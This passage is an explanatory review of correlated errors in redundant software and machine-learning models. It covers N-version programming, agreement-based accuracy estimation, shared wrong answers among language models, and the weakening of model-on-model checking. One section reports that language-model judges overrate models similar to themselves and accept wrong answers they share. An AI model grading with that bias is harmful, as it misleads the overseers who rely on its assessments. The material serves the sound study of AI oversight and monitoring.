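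Some pairs were much worse than that. Version 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 tests, and version 8, from Virginia, failed on 94 of those. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.03. Someone who used version 8 to check version 25 might have missed nearly every failure. Comparing outputs would catch a joint failure if the two wrong outputs differed, but the experiment counted joint failures whether or not they did, so it doesn't show how many would have been missed.

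About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test where the second did. But a common fault need not cause joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

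The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that. People are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models make programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

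### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Even models that share many errors can help to estimate accuracy on new data. Across many networks, accuracy on new data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data, but fitting that line requires new labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that *agreement*, the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer, tends to follow nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels. The line is

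Φ⁻¹(new) = a × Φ⁻¹(old) + b

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The user measures the agreement of every pair of networks on the old and the new data, fits a and b to those pairs, and then puts each network's accuracy on the old data into the same equation.

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs newly collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network that is 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, the equation gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to labelled accuracies gives 87.9%.

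The table shows some of their results. R² measures how well the line fits, with 1 being a perfect fit. The last two columns give the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates from a refined version of the agreement method and from average thresholded confidence.

| New data | R², agreement | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Error, agreement | Error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
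| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 0.842, 0.857 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 0.993 | 0.946, 0.972 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 0.952, 0.954 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Lymph-node slides (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 0.373, 0.381 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 0.700, 0.411 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Unlike with confidence-based estimates, the method's user can see when to distrust it. On the lymph-node slides, the agreement points do not form a line, which the user can see without any new diagnoses. In Baek and colleagues' data, the accuracy points formed a line exactly when the agreement points did. A good fit can still give an inaccurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another new collection, R² was 0.996, but the two slopes differed significantly and the average error was 3.9 points.

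The refined method needs at least three networks. They can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training. Such copies gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on the new ImageNet photographs. The agreement and accuracy lines had matching slopes only for neural networks, not for random forests and other older methods.

### When the models agree too much

The two lines match only if the networks' agreement falls on new data in step with their accuracy. This is less likely for *foundation models*, which users often adapt to a task with only a little further training. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making versions of one such model differ: giving each version random starting weights in its last layer, showing each the training data in a different order, or training each on a random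 tenth of the data. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates as a percentage of the true value. For the questions, the measure was F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, instead of accuracy.

| What differed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
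| Order of training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When versions of a model differed only in the order or choice of their training data, they agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data. As in correlated failure, the models become less accurate but their agreement, which should reveal this, barely changes. An accuracy estimate based on that agreement will therefore be too high.

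Combining language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families also worked. On questions about Amazon reviews, the error in predicted accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for thresholded confidence. The comparison leaves out shifts where the agreement line fitted poorly, in keeping with the method's recommended use. When the models had no further training on the task, their agreement did not reliably predict their accuracy.

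Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They analysed simple networks in which the first layer's weights stay random and training changes only the last layer. They proved that whether disagreement follows an exact line depends on whether two such networks share their random weights, their training data or neither, and on how many weights they have. With a penalty on large weights, the line is only approximate.

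Even where the line was exact, only its slope had to match that of the line for error. Its intercept could differ, and a wrong intercept pushes every estimate in the same direction. If the intercept in the CIFAR-10.1 example were 0.2 lower, the estimate would be 84.2% instead of 88.6%. The theory covers networks that predict numbers from bell-shaped data, so it shows that the match can fail but not how often this happens for image classifiers. The impossibility result still applies, because agreement depends only on the inputs.

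### A good average with hidden errors

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues included the agreement method, which ranked models effectively on 20 of the 29 datasets, one more than thresholded confidence. Its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.979 on RxRx1, which contains cell images from different laboratory batches, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. The models were miscalibrated on both datasets, and more so on RxRx1, where the ranking was better. Earlier theory assumed calibration to derive a link between agreement and accuracy, but these results suggest that the method doesn't need calibration. Agreement uses only the predicted classes, so inflated confidence does not affect it directly.

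A method can estimate average accuracy well but perform poorly on individual cases. Suppose two networks classify chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy. On familiar X-rays, each is right 90% of the time and they agree on 92%. At a new hospital, each is right 70% of the time and they agree on 73%. On a probit scale, both changes fit a line with slope 0.8 and intercept −0.5, so the agreement method estimates the new accuracy almost perfectly.

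The second network can be used to check the first by flagging films on which they disagree. Of 1,000 new films, they disagree on 270. With two classes, exactly one network is wrong in each disagreement, and because the networks are equally accurate, each is wrong on 135 of those films. The first network makes 300 errors, so the second makes the same error on the other 165, giving a miss rate of 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.60 on familiar films. The estimate succeeds because, unlike a check on individual films, it starts from the overall error rate on labelled familiar films, which includes the shared errors. Agreement only has to show how much harder the new films are.

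Agreement can even rise as accuracy falls. If two equally accurate networks make independent errors on a two-class task, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

where a is their accuracy. This is 0.58 at an accuracy of 70%, 0.58 again at 30%, and 0.68 at 20%. When networks misclassify most of a group, the less accurate ones therefore agree more. Something like this may explain the agreement method's rank correlation of −0.530 on CheXpert, whose test set consisted only of ill women. On Camelyon17 the correlation was −0.637, but there the poor fit that Baek and colleagues found would have warned a user. The method also did badly on a set of photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them, with a correlation of 0.197. Choosing pictures that one network gets wrong probably also selects errors that other networks share.

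### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. It used published answers from 349 models on one leaderboard (HuggingFace) and 71 on another (HELM). The average was 42% on HuggingFace, where random wrong answers would match 13% of the time, and 60% on HELM, where they would match a third of the time. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

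When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, an average pair of HELM models from different companies gives the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to 74%.

These figures are not miss rates. Suppose a second model answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the first model's. It misses an error only if it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer, so

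miss rate = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

If the second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors, and the two wrong answers match 60% of the time, the miss rate is 0.30. If the match rate rises to 74%, the miss rate stays at 0.30 only if the second model's error rate on those questions falls to about 41%. A stronger checker may well have an error rate that low, since it makes fewer errors overall. The trend in matching answers is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that stronger models are worse at checking each other.

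Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models are right together on most questions even if they have nothing in common. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models. For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, k is 0.5. But this calculation counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, instead uses the probability that the models would choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options.

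They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of hard questions. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it, because strong models that all gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error.

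Shared errors also affect *judges*, language models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

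Voting among many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answers can't tell which model was right.

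### Why disagreement shrinks as models grow

Larger models may also make ensemble disagreement less informative. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with what happens when the members of an ensemble are themselves ensembles. As in the earlier example, four networks disagree by 1 bit if two give a patient a pneumonia probability of 1 and two give 0. Now put the networks in pairs, each with a 1 and a 0, and treat each pair as a single model. Both pairs predict 0.5, so they agree perfectly and the disagreement is zero. In general, the total disagreement D splits into two parts:

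D(all networks) = D(between groups) + D(within groups)

As the groups get larger, their averages become more alike and the first part shrinks towards zero. A user who can see only the groups' predictions then measures almost no disagreement. The averaged prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. A referral rule based on plain entropy would therefore still send the patient to a doctor, but one based on disagreement would not.

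Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With larger groups, disagreement on pictures of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for telling those pictures from familiar ones slowly fell too. Wider single networks showed a similar effect. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement shrank as the networks grew wider, while accuracy stayed about the same.

A monitor can work just as well when models disagree less, because inputs can keep the same ranking even if all the disagreement values fall. On the handwritten digits, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, though a fixed alarm threshold would still have become less sensitive. Kirsch notes that other researchers found that detection became markedly worse for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

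Kirsch's explanation is that a wide network already averages many internal predictions, as an ensemble does. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network and recovered most of the disagreement found in an ensemble of separately trained networks. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The sub-networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's plain entropy.

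### Which differences reduce shared errors

The easiest way to get a second model is to train the same design again from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that, of the ensemble methods they review, training each network separately in full gives the strongest uncertainty estimates. Such ensembles were also the best calibrated on heavily corrupted images. Changing only the last layer's starting weights was enough for the agreement method, but it helped only partly under cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' satellite networks, which shared everything except that layer.

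Checking a language model against one with a different architecture or developer helps somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' regression on HuggingFace models, the rate of matching wrong answers is 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company. For an average pair that shares neither, the rate is still about 40%, three times the chance level. Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, a design quite unlike the usual transformer, may not make errors much more diverse.

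Different training data might be expected to help more, since models pick up mistaken facts from their data, but the evidence is mixed. Foundation models trained on random tenths of the same collection still agreed too much. Language models trained on different text collections followed a single accuracy line, and the 2024 study suggests that those collections may have been very similar.

The case for a second model that uses a different kind of input is mainly theoretical. Suppose half of a hospital's films are blurred, and a network misreads 30% of the blurred films and 10% of the sharp ones. A second film network with the same error rates on blurred and sharp films, but otherwise independent errors, and the first would both be wrong about (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 5% of patients. If the second model instead used blood tests and was wrong about 20% of patients, whether or not their films were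 blurred, both would be wrong about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. All three models have the same average accuracy. The advantage is larger when blur has more effect on the first network's errors. If that network misreads 60% of the blurred films and none of the sharp ones, it would share errors with a similar film network on 18% of patients, but with a blood-test model that still has a 20% error rate on only 6%.

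A human reader also has a different history from a network, but people share misconceptions too, as the 27 programs showed. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. This suggests that a panel of people would be more varied, although similar responses aren't necessarily shared errors. Goel and colleagues cite an early sign that image networks trained on more data make more human-like mistakes, which would make a person a less independent check on them.

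A hospital can measure the overlap between its model's errors and its reader's. The reader assesses cases with known diagnoses without seeing the model's answers, and the hospital calculates the share of the model's errors that the reader repeats. If the true share is 30%, an estimate based on 100 model errors will usually be within about 9 percentage points of it. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 cases.
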